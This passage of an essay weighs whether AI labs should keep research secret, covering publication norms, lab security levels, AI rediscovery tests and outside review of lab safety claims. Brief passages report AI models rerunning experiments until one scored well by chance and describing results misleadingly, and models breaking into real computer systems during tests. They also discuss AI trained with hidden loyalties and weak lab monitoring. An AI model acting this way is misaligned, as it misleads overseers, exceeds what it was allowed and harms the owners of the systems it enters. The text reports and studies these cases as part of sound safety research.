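Authors can also leave out details. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) ranks what they might release: a bare idea, pseudocode (an outline of a program), a detailed paper, trained models, source code and a finished product. Each takes less skill to use than the one before. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, published only its pseudocode because cheats could have used the full program to win money online.

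Under *review before publication*, someone other than the authors can ask for changes or refuse permission to publish. The Partnership on AI suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, that would include social scientists and science-fiction writers. It warned that researchers will avoid a slow review, so low-risk papers should pass quickly.

A stricter measure is to share the work only with trusted people, though it can be hard to decide whom to trust. For example, researchers who find a better way to fake videos could tell the people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build detectors.

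The strictest measure is *non-disclosure by default*, under which results stay inside the organisation unless somebody makes a case for releasing them.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI issued six recommendations for responsible publication, addressed to researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. It can't enforce them, and it thinks publishing as openly as possible is usually the responsible choice. Conferences and journals have limited power too, because authors can post a paper online before any reviewer sees it. Hagendorff cites a survey that asked mathematicians whether they would publish a method for breaking encryption. They typically answered that they would post it immediately: "It's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do."

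### Withholding an idea or a model

All of these measures can apply to an idea or to a finished model. OpenAI described the method behind GPT-2 but held back the model. Four years later, it let customers use GPT-4 but kept the method secret. In September 2026, Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, citing safety, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

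Withholding a model keeps the public from misusing it but doesn't stop other labs from building their own. Withholding the idea behind the model slows those labs down but doesn't restrain the model's users, so a lab that mainly fears misuse has more reason to withhold the model. One would expect a lab protecting its profits to sell access to a model while hiding how it works, though a lab that feared other developers more than its customers might do the same.

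### Hagendorff's criteria for "forbidden knowledge"

Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He considers only results that would do harm if they became public, not knowledge that a religion forbids or that comes from unethical experiments. He assesses these results by five criteria, and the table shows how the criteria apply to the poker program and to a general training method.

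| Criterion | Poker program | General training method |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Players and poker sites lose money | Anything from none to a catastrophe, depending on the models people build |
| Imminence of harm | Immediate | After somebody trains a model and misuses it |
| Ease of access | Easy once the code is public | Easy to read about, but large models need scarce compute |
| Skill needed | Little, with a finished program | A lot for large models, less for improving existing ones |
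| Awareness of the danger or misuse | Easy to foresee, though a victim may not notice | Hard to foresee, or to trace back to the method |

The criteria clearly favour withholding the poker program's code, but for the training method, most of the answers depend on what somebody later builds with it. Hagendorff accepts this limitation. Because machine learning has countless uses, he thinks trying to restrict foundational research is misguided and limits make sense only for narrow applications such as synthetic media. Even these limits trouble him because they reduce scientific freedom. His criteria therefore give little support to special secrecy for the most general insights.

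Hagendorff also argues that the danger of a piece of knowledge depends partly on the society in which it is used. For example, researchers trained software to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Such software is far more dangerous where gay people are persecuted. A later researcher who confirmed the result kept the source of his photographs secret.

### Two organisations that chose secrecy for safety

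The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with no product to protect, adopted non-disclosure by default in 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute was looking for basic concepts that would make it possible to build AI with the right goals, and couldn't predict what else those concepts might lead to.

Soares thought MIRI should share its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in a calculation and so makes the result more trustworthy but no faster to compute. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though an engineer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Discoveries of that kind might speed up dangerous AI many years later. Soares couldn't tell in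 advance which kind MIRI would make, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

Besides the danger, Soares thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed meetings because they no longer had to judge whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it to a colleague. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, which he considered a real drawback.

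Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would be useful because it would generate data about the consequences of such a policy, but it generated very little. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. He also said the work had gone too slowly, although speed had been one of the reasons for secrecy. Most of MIRI's other research stayed secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading, or whether critics would have found the theory's flaws sooner if it had been published. By 2024 MIRI had turned from this kind of research to warning policymakers and the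 public about superintelligence.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a more detailed policy in July 2022. Its head, Connor Leahy, had decided as a student not to release his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could speed up the development of general AI, and expressly excludes anything that is merely embarrassing. Its examples include code or techniques that train networks faster, and attention hazards such as the fact that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a technique that somebody else has published.

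The policy sorts projects into three levels:

- *Secret* projects have a written list of the individuals who may know about them.
- *Private* projects are open to named groups, such as the whole company or another lab.
- *Public* projects are open to anyone.

Any employee can ask to make a new project secret, and the default is to agree. Publishing private work requires the consent of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company dismisses anyone, including its leaders, who leaks on purpose.

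Conjecture restricts secrets even among its own staff, and justifies this with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. MIRI's researchers valued being able to talk freely with one another, but Conjecture gave up some of that freedom to reduce leaks.

The outside advisers make it harder for Conjecture to publish something dangerous by mistake, but they can't make it publish harmless work. A company would also want to keep a faster training method for itself, so the policy can't show whether a particular secret is kept for safety or for commercial advantage. The policy's results are also hard to judge, because Conjecture would ideally hide even the number of secret projects from anyone who doesn't need to know it.

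### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios noted in 2018. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) named the type of network and the general kinds of training and data, but gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons.

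Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding research, though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. His ranking of competition above safety is unusually good evidence of motive, because OpenAI would have looked better if he had put safety first. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to favour openness in its early years.

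Some people suggested that legal risk was a third motive, because AI companies were facing lawsuits over copyrighted training material and describing their data would give potential opponents more to use. Sutskever didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data.

OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Such advisers could be a useful check, but OpenAI would choose them and decide what to show them.

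Google DeepMind was once known for publishing its breakthroughs. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) repeats the newspaper's explanation that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting. The rules also reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

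Six months is a meaningful commercial delay. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to get a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a rival whose methods were all six months out of date would need about 1.7 times as much compute (the square root of 3) to get the same result. Embargoing a single paper would normally have a much smaller effect.

DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of the embargo. According to Nolan, in early 2023 the company hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki Data, the firm that collected these figures, suggests that the tighter rules made DeepMind less attractive. But staff also mentioned low morale and the pay offered elsewhere. Anthropic, which also withholds research, hired more of the people who left than any other company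 did, so a wish to publish can't be the main explanation.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, said that "there's so much commercial pressure" that companies across the industry can't share some things as openly as before (Albergotti 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame, but understandable. He also thought that less sharing was slowing AI down, and that this might be a good thing. If he is right, secrecy that companies adopted for profit may have reduced a development hazard by accident.

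### How an outsider could identify the motive

The Partnership on AI warned that a company might present an overly restrictive policy as responsible when its aim was to protect intellectual property. Hagendorff adds that a lab that shows a result only to selected colleagues or journalists may be using secrecy as marketing. Outsiders can't observe these motives directly, but they can compare what a company withholds with what the danger would require.

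The kind of information AI developers withhold can suggest why they withhold it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found them most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effects. Training details could help somebody build a dangerous system. Figures on use and its effects would seldom help with that, so commercial, legal or privacy concerns are a more plausible reason for withholding them.

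The length of a delay is another clue to a lab's motive. A lab that fears misuse would wait until a defence was ready, however long that took, whereas a fixed six-month embargo looks more like an attempt to keep a lead over competitors.

A lab worried only about danger could show its methods to qualified people who have no competing product and let them publish their conclusions. In October 2026, Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

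The best evidence of a safety motive is restraint that costs the company money. Google presumably gave up sales by restricting Argon, and Moonshot accepted a lower score on a hacking test when it removed security material from Kimi's training. Both decisions concerned models rather than ideas. Keeping a profitable idea secret usually costs a company little and may earn it a lot, so secrecy alone is not evidence of the company's motive. A company would show more clearly that it was putting safety first if it promptly published a safety technique that gave it a commercial advantage.

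### One mistake among ten groups

A dangerous result may be published even if every research group cares about safety, because it takes only one group to publish it. Suppose ten groups have the same result, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. That chance would be 19% with two groups and about 88% with twenty.

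Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Asking what the whole field should do, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, doesn't solve it, because a group can ask sincerely and still get the answer wrong.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but they read the same papers and consult many of the same experts. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance of publication would be only 10%. If a shared blind spot misled every group 5% of the time, and separate mistakes accounted for the rest of each group's 10% error rate, the chance would be about 45%.

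Groups can also be too cautious, and how much this matters depends on the rule for publishing. In the table, ten hypothetical groups make independent mistakes, each with a 10% chance of judging a dangerous result safe and a 10% chance of judging a safe one dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous result comes out | Safe result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
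| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

When any group can publish alone, one group's excessive caution hardly matters, because another will publish the safe result, but one group's misjudgment can also release a dangerous result. If every group has a veto, most safe results stay hidden, because a single overcautious group can block them. A vote does well at both releasing safe results and withholding dangerous ones, which is an argument for having several groups decide together.

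A vote would work less well in practice than it does in the table. If a shared blind spot misled every group in the same 5% of cases, the vote would be wrong in those cases too. To vote, groups have to know that the others have the same result, and a group that reveals its secret to find out gives more people a chance to leak it. Rival companies are unlikely to show each other their best unpublished methods, and a group that loses the vote can still publish.

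### Where norms work and where they fail

Voluntary restraint has worked best for narrow results with little money at stake. The makers of Pluribus could see exactly whom the program would hurt, and they lost little by withholding it. Leahy withheld only an inferior copy of GPT-2. Conjecture relied partly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was a strong enough deterrent because so few people worked on AI safety at the time.

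General training methods are worth far more, and many more people are looking for them. The Partnership on AI warns that if a lab delays a release to work on safeguards, a competitor may use the delay to launch a similar system without any. Competition encourages labs to hide their methods from each other, probably more effectively than any norm does. But it also encourages each lab to use its own methods as quickly as possible, and a rule about publication doesn't prevent that.

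Hagendorff answers the objection that somebody else will make the discovery anyway by arguing that restraint can spread to other researchers, and that others will make a major discovery only "with a certain likelihood". If others have a 50% chance of finding a result each year, there is a 25% chance that it will remain undiscovered after two years. This is a reasonable argument for withholding an unusual idea, but a much weaker one for withholding an obvious improvement that several labs are already testing.

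Open-weight developers are a further obstacle. A norm among American labs doesn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, and anyone who downloads an open model can study its design, though not necessarily how it was trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that open developers disclose more than the average company. Openness can be profitable, since a company gains influence when others build on its software. These developers would lose some of that benefit by joining a norm of secrecy.

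Voluntary norms have no independent enforcer. Hagendorff notes that scientists may play down risks in order to publish, and that a code of conduct can serve merely to deflect criticism. Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for its silence about GPT-4, but told Vincent that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. She wanted agreed rules and independent scrutiny.

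Even if every lab limited what it published, staff who change jobs might still spread the research. When Albergotti asked people at leading labs whether secrecy slows progress, they tended to say that it doesn't, because researchers move between companies so quickly that the labs might as well publish.

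## Whether AI insights can be kept secret

A lab that decides not to publish an insight may still fail to keep it secret. An employee may take it to a competitor, a thief may steal it, or another lab may work it out independently. Better security makes theft and careless leaks less likely, but it can't stop a rival from making the same discovery.

In July 2026, RAND published the most detailed study of how to prevent theft and leaks, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They adapted an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights and gathered the views of 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also interviewed eight experts at length and searched the literature for past thefts. The experts judged which kinds of attack each of five classes of attacker could carry out and which precautions would help. The researchers compared the two sets of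 ratings to see where a proposed level of security was too weak or stricter than necessary.

The result is organised expert opinion. The study didn't test any lab's defences by attacking them, or estimate how likely any lab is to lose a secret. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is probably a better guide to how thieves work than to how much the precautions would slow research. The workshop took place more than a year before the 2026 wave of attacks with AI agents, so the ratings may underestimate what a lone attacker can now do.

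### What makes an insight easy to lose

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. One is its size, since a person can memorise a tuning trick but would have to copy a great deal of code to steal a complete training system.

An insight is more likely to leak when more people need it for their work. Conjecture calculates that 30 people who are each 99% likely to keep a secret have a 74% chance of all keeping it, while 300 such people have about a 5% chance. This is why the RAND study treats *compartmentalisation*, or dividing secrets among small groups that can't see each other's work, as the main principle of defence.

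The medium is the form the insight takes, such as code, slides or somebody's memory. Encrypting all of a lab's files doesn't protect what its researchers remember. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. They may guess part of a model's design from its answers, speed and test scores, and a lab that wants to sell access can't hide all of these.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Its shelf life ends when a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it. After an independent discovery, the method may be just as valuable, but the original lab no longer controls who has it.

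The experts worried most about people. They thought several routes were open even to the least capable attackers, because these routes depended more on a lab's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, makes a similar point about job changes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She told the senators that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one company or country to another.

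Labs also lose secrets to theft. According to Toner, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. These cases show that labs are vulnerable, but we can't infer from them how often thieves succeed, because a successful thief may never be caught.

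### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each of their five security levels to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at the third level also meets the requirements of the first two.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Require more than a password to log in, encrypt disks, monitor important computers |
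| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it, train staff, follow set procedures when people leave |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Classify documents, list who may know each secret, screen new staff, watch for unusual behaviour, ban personal devices for research |
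| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Cut sensitive systems off from outside networks, shield rooms against eavesdropping, require two people for access to the most sensitive insights, restrict travel and remote work |
| 5 | A thousand leading specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | Employ only people with security clearance on some insights, ban remote work on them, keep the most secret groups entirely separate, possibly house staff on site |

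The third level slows people down, though defence contractors and other regulated companies work under similar rules. At the fourth, researchers would leave their phones outside the secure area and could work from home only at an approved address. The lab would review what they published or posted on social media, and might require them to report personal relationships. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier lab could run its own model inside the secure area, but a smaller company might have to work without a coding assistant.

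The fifth level interferes with research more directly, because nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most secret groups. Training a model means combining a network design, data and a learning algorithm, and somebody has to understand how they interact. If the people who know about the data can't talk to the people who know about the algorithm, the lab may miss an improvement or take much longer to find the cause of a failure.

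A company may also need a government's help to reach the top two levels. Specially built facilities and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that might need such protection to start planning early. According to Toner, state employment law may also discourage companies from vetting and monitoring their staff intensively. She suggests that Congress consider removing such barriers, but wants companies to focus this scrutiny on individuals with access to the most sensitive secrets, because American labs would lose many of their best researchers under broad measures against immigrants.

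Even all this wouldn't guarantee secrecy. The study describes each of the first four levels as likely to stop the class of attacker it is designed for, but says only that the fifth "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

The experts broadly agreed about basic security and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about shielded rooms and similar physical measures, which people with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered essential and some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or too expensive. They also disagreed about whether strict security was worth the lost productivity. Both sides accepted that strict security would slow labs down and that weaker measures would leave them exposed, so this dispute was about how valuable the secrets are.

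### The case for locking down the labs

Some people think the secrets are valuable enough to justify the top levels of protection now. They argue that labs are already making the discoveries that will lead to superintelligence, so the ideas need protecting years before anyone builds the models that use them. If the United States kept those ideas to itself, its labs could have an advantage equivalent to having ten or a hundred times as much compute. The labs would have time to make the resulting systems safe with a lead of a year or two, but not with a month or two.

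Supporters of a lockdown also think it could work. Many employees may know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but perhaps only a few dozen people need the details, and a lab could vet and isolate those people. Trading firms already keep strategies secret that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. That precedent is encouraging, but trading firms can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for a year or more. California, where several of the leading labs are based, bars most such agreements.

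A lab would fall behind its competitors if it alone accepted a 10% slowdown. Supporters reply that if every American lab accepted it, the United States would still gain, because its rivals would lose far more. Whether they are right depends on how much of the rivals' progress comes from American secrets.

A lock-down makes the American lead over a foreign rival grow faster only if it reduces the rival's progress by more than it reduces that of American labs. Suppose that American labs make 100 units of progress a year, while the rival makes 60 through its own research and gains 30 through leaks, so the lead grows by 10 units a year. A lock-down that slows the labs by 10% and halves the leaks would leave the labs with 90 units and the rival with 75, so the lead would grow by 15. But if the rival gained only 10 units from leaks, the same lock-down would reduce the growth in the lead from 30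 units a year to 25.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much leaks help Chinese labs. Toner's testimony is some evidence that their own research matters a great deal. She calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and says it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that China's advances rest solely on theft. Distillation probably helps Chinese companies too. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million distillation exchanges, made through over 24,000 accounts, to three of them. But Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason they keep up.

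Her testimony weakens the prediction that American labs would pull far ahead if they stopped leaking, though it doesn't refute the case for better security, which she also supports. The leading labs have published little about their methods for several years, yet Chinese models are still only months behind. Supporters of a lock-down can attribute this to widespread leaks, but it would also happen if Chinese researchers were making many of the same discoveries themselves.

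### Tests of independent rediscovery

Academics took between two and six years to match GCHQ's secret discoveries in cryptography. Many more people work on similar problems in AI research, and they increasingly have AI systems to help them. Researchers have begun to test how well those systems can rediscover results they haven't seen.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, run by Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent human invention called self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two AI models that had never seen the paper introducing it to invent a training method that beat an existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

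Neither model came close to the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from older published methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and described the results misleadingly. A rival relying on these models would have had to check everything they reported.

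Two newer models were probably trained on the paper but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. This is mildly good news for secrecy, since a rival who overhears an idea may still need the details to make it work. But human experts might do better than these models, and Epoch AI tested only one invention.

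*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* supports the same conclusion. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

AI models do much better when the task is to improve something incrementally. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested how well 18 models could reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the best human recipe took 2,600. Without internet access, Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. In mid-2025, agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to a similar program even with detailed hints.

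Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and the best models did better mainly because they ran and interpreted their experiments more carefully. None found a fundamentally new method. The successful ideas resembled published ones, so the models may have been reproducing ideas from their training data, and some of the tricks may not help with large models. The result is therefore weak evidence about secrets unlike anything published. It is more worrying for a lab whose secret is a clever adjustment to a published method, since a competitor could ask the same AI model for improvements and get the same answer.

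### How automated research could shorten a secret's life

AI systems are also learning to find good results with fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The paper compared the models' results with the best result on each task from 24 human experts working under the same conditions.

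Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $280 with the model and about $9,100 with an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency figure may matter more for rediscovery, because a rival only has to reach a result someone else has already reached. In Tadepalli's simple model of research, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs nearly three years to discover what the leader discovers in one. If AI made the smaller lab's experiments 2.3 times as productive, that lab would need just under two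 years.

That calculation holds only if gains on small tasks carry over to frontier research, and they may not. Every task in TasteVal ran on a single chip and gave quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks this could have been chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a truly new component. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the tasks may have been a poor test of originality.

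Researchers who work alongside AI are speeding up too. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. This task also has a clear score, but a lot of valuable know-how in AI consists of such improvements.

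A simple formula shows what faster rediscovery does to the value of security. Suppose that leaks occur at an average rate of *a* a year and independent discoveries at a rate of *b* a year, and that both are equally likely at any time. The average life of a secret, in years, is then

1 / (a + b)

In the table, ordinary secrecy allows a leak every two years on average (*a* = 0.5), and special measures reduce this to one every ten years (*a* = 0.1). All the rates are invented.

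| Secret | Discoveries a year (*b*) | Average life with ordinary secrecy | Average life with special measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious improvement | 2 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Unusual idea | 0.1 | 20 months | 5 years |
| Unusual idea, with AI making discovery four times as fast | 0.4 | 13 months | 2 years |

Special measures keep the obvious improvement secret for about one extra month, which hardly justifies isolating anyone. They keep the unusual idea secret for more than three extra years, but only 11 extra months once AI speeds up discovery. Automated research therefore shortens the time a secret lasts and reduces what a lab gains by guarding it more strictly.

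This effect could be weaker if the best automated researchers stay inside the labs that build them, or if rivals lack the chips to run their own. A lab that automates its research might also need to tell fewer people about each result, leaving fewer who could leak it or take it to another employer. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may reveal material to staff who aren't supposed to see it. Someone who stole the weights of a capable automated researcher could also use them to rediscover many of the lab's methods.

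### What ordinary secrecy can protect

Ordinary secrecy, up to about the third level, should keep a detailed training recipe from hobbyists and most criminals. Many of them couldn't use the recipe anyway, so the protection matters most for cheap methods of strengthening an open-weight model. But if such a method is also simple, ordinary secrecy may not keep it from them for long.

Ordinary secrecy can protect the details of an AI insight from a rival company, but probably not the general idea. The threat of a lawsuit may stop a departing employee from copying files, but the employee will still remember which approaches worked and which failed. A secret that rivals could find by trying variations on published work may last only a few months, while a recipe that depends on many expensive experiments could last a year or more. These are rough guesses, though Google DeepMind's reported six-month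 embargo on some papers suggests that the company also expects secrets to stay useful for months.

Ordinary secrecy offers little protection against a major state that makes a lab a priority. The third level isn't meant to stop such an attacker, so a lab at that level depends on foreign intelligence agencies assigning their best people to other targets. Ordinary secrecy can still make theft slower and more expensive, and it may be enough against a state that is only moderately interested.

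Special measures help most with an unusual and dangerous insight that few people know and rivals are unlikely to find soon. The lab would have to recognise such an insight almost at once, because it can't isolate hundreds of employees who have already heard the secret.

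## How secrecy can increase the danger

Special secrecy measures could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. A lab that confines a powerful method to a few dozen vetted employees makes theft less likely but may make accidents or abuse inside the lab more likely.

Critics argue that secrecy can increase the danger because outsiders can't check whether a lab is safe, fewer people work on safety, a small group gains too much power, and insiders can protect their own interests in the name of security.

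### Checking a lab's claims about safety

The evaluation group METR has tried to check such claims from outside. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Risk Report, about the danger of AI companies losing control of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process, describes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) how little opportunity for discovery it allowed.

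METR had to plan its argument before seeing the evidence, because every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It asked whether any model reasoned in an internal code instead of English, and all four companies answered no. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding a danger nobody had thought of.

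Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss all the material. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many points the group had missed.

Later reviews found differences between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it published. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested,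 so someone who read only the public version could easily have been too confident.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the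 company's estimate was to two.

The best reply is that outsiders can check a lab's claims without the public seeing everything. METR could publish these criticisms because Anthropic had shown it unpublished material. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

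Preparing for an outside review can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff, while assembling material to share with METR, discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

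### Fewer people looking for flaws

Secrecy also limits who can do safety research. Researchers can't find flaws in a training method they haven't seen. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to criticise a lab's methods, but they are also the people the lab most wants to keep from seeing those methods.

Sharing a method with more people raises both the chance that someone will notice a flaw and the chance that someone will leak the method. In all but the last row of this invented example, each person has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the method.

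| Who sees the method | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 18% | 10% |
| 50 people | 64% | 39% |
| 200 people | 98% | 87% |
| 10 specialists, each with a 10% chance of spotting the flaw | 65% | 10% |

Ten well-chosen specialists examine dangerous methods about as well as 50 ordinary readers and are much less likely to leak them. This is a good argument against publishing such methods so that more people can examine them. Publication would also help the many researchers who want to make AI more capable, and outsiders without enough computing power couldn't test some of the methods anyway.

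The calculation depends on the lab knowing which specialists to choose. If the flaw is of an unexpected kind, ten specialists with similar training may all miss it, and the person most likely to notice it may work in another field. Selective access is therefore better for checking known dangers than for discovering new ones.

### Power in a few hands

Secrecy helps a leading lab stay ahead, and Cotra warns that even a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming advantage if AI progress accelerates steeply. Secrecy also makes it easier to train an AI with a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve the interests of whoever built it. If governments and armies relied on such an AI, its makers could gain influence over them without their knowledge.

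Publishing a method for training large models would spread this power mainly to other companies and states with enough chips, some of which might be more dangerous than the leader. Cotra accepts that complete openness about research would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

A paper on a general training method probably wouldn't reveal a model's secret loyalty, because the loyalty could come from particular examples or rewards used in one training run. An inspector would need to see the records of that run. The argument about secret loyalties therefore supports inspection more than publication. But inspection doesn't reduce a lab's lead, and a lab that passes every inspection could still become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

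### Kantrowitz and the uses of secrecy

Kantrowitz, the physicist whom Bostrom quotes in defence of openness, made the classic case that secrecy protects insiders. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) defines openness as public access to the information people need for public decisions. Kantrowitz admitted that openness also strengthens adversaries, but he agreed with Niels Bohr that a democracy gains more from it than its adversaries do, at least in a long peacetime rivalry.

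Kantrowitz's explanation distinguishes *ordinary errors*, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from *cherished errors*, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project critics have no outside audience, so the dispute becomes a political battle that the more powerful side wins. Secrecy also holds back new ideas, because an inventor usually has to persuade people outside a hierarchy before anyone inside it will listen. Kantrowitz thought this mattered most for large technical advances, where nobody can plan around the errors beforehand.

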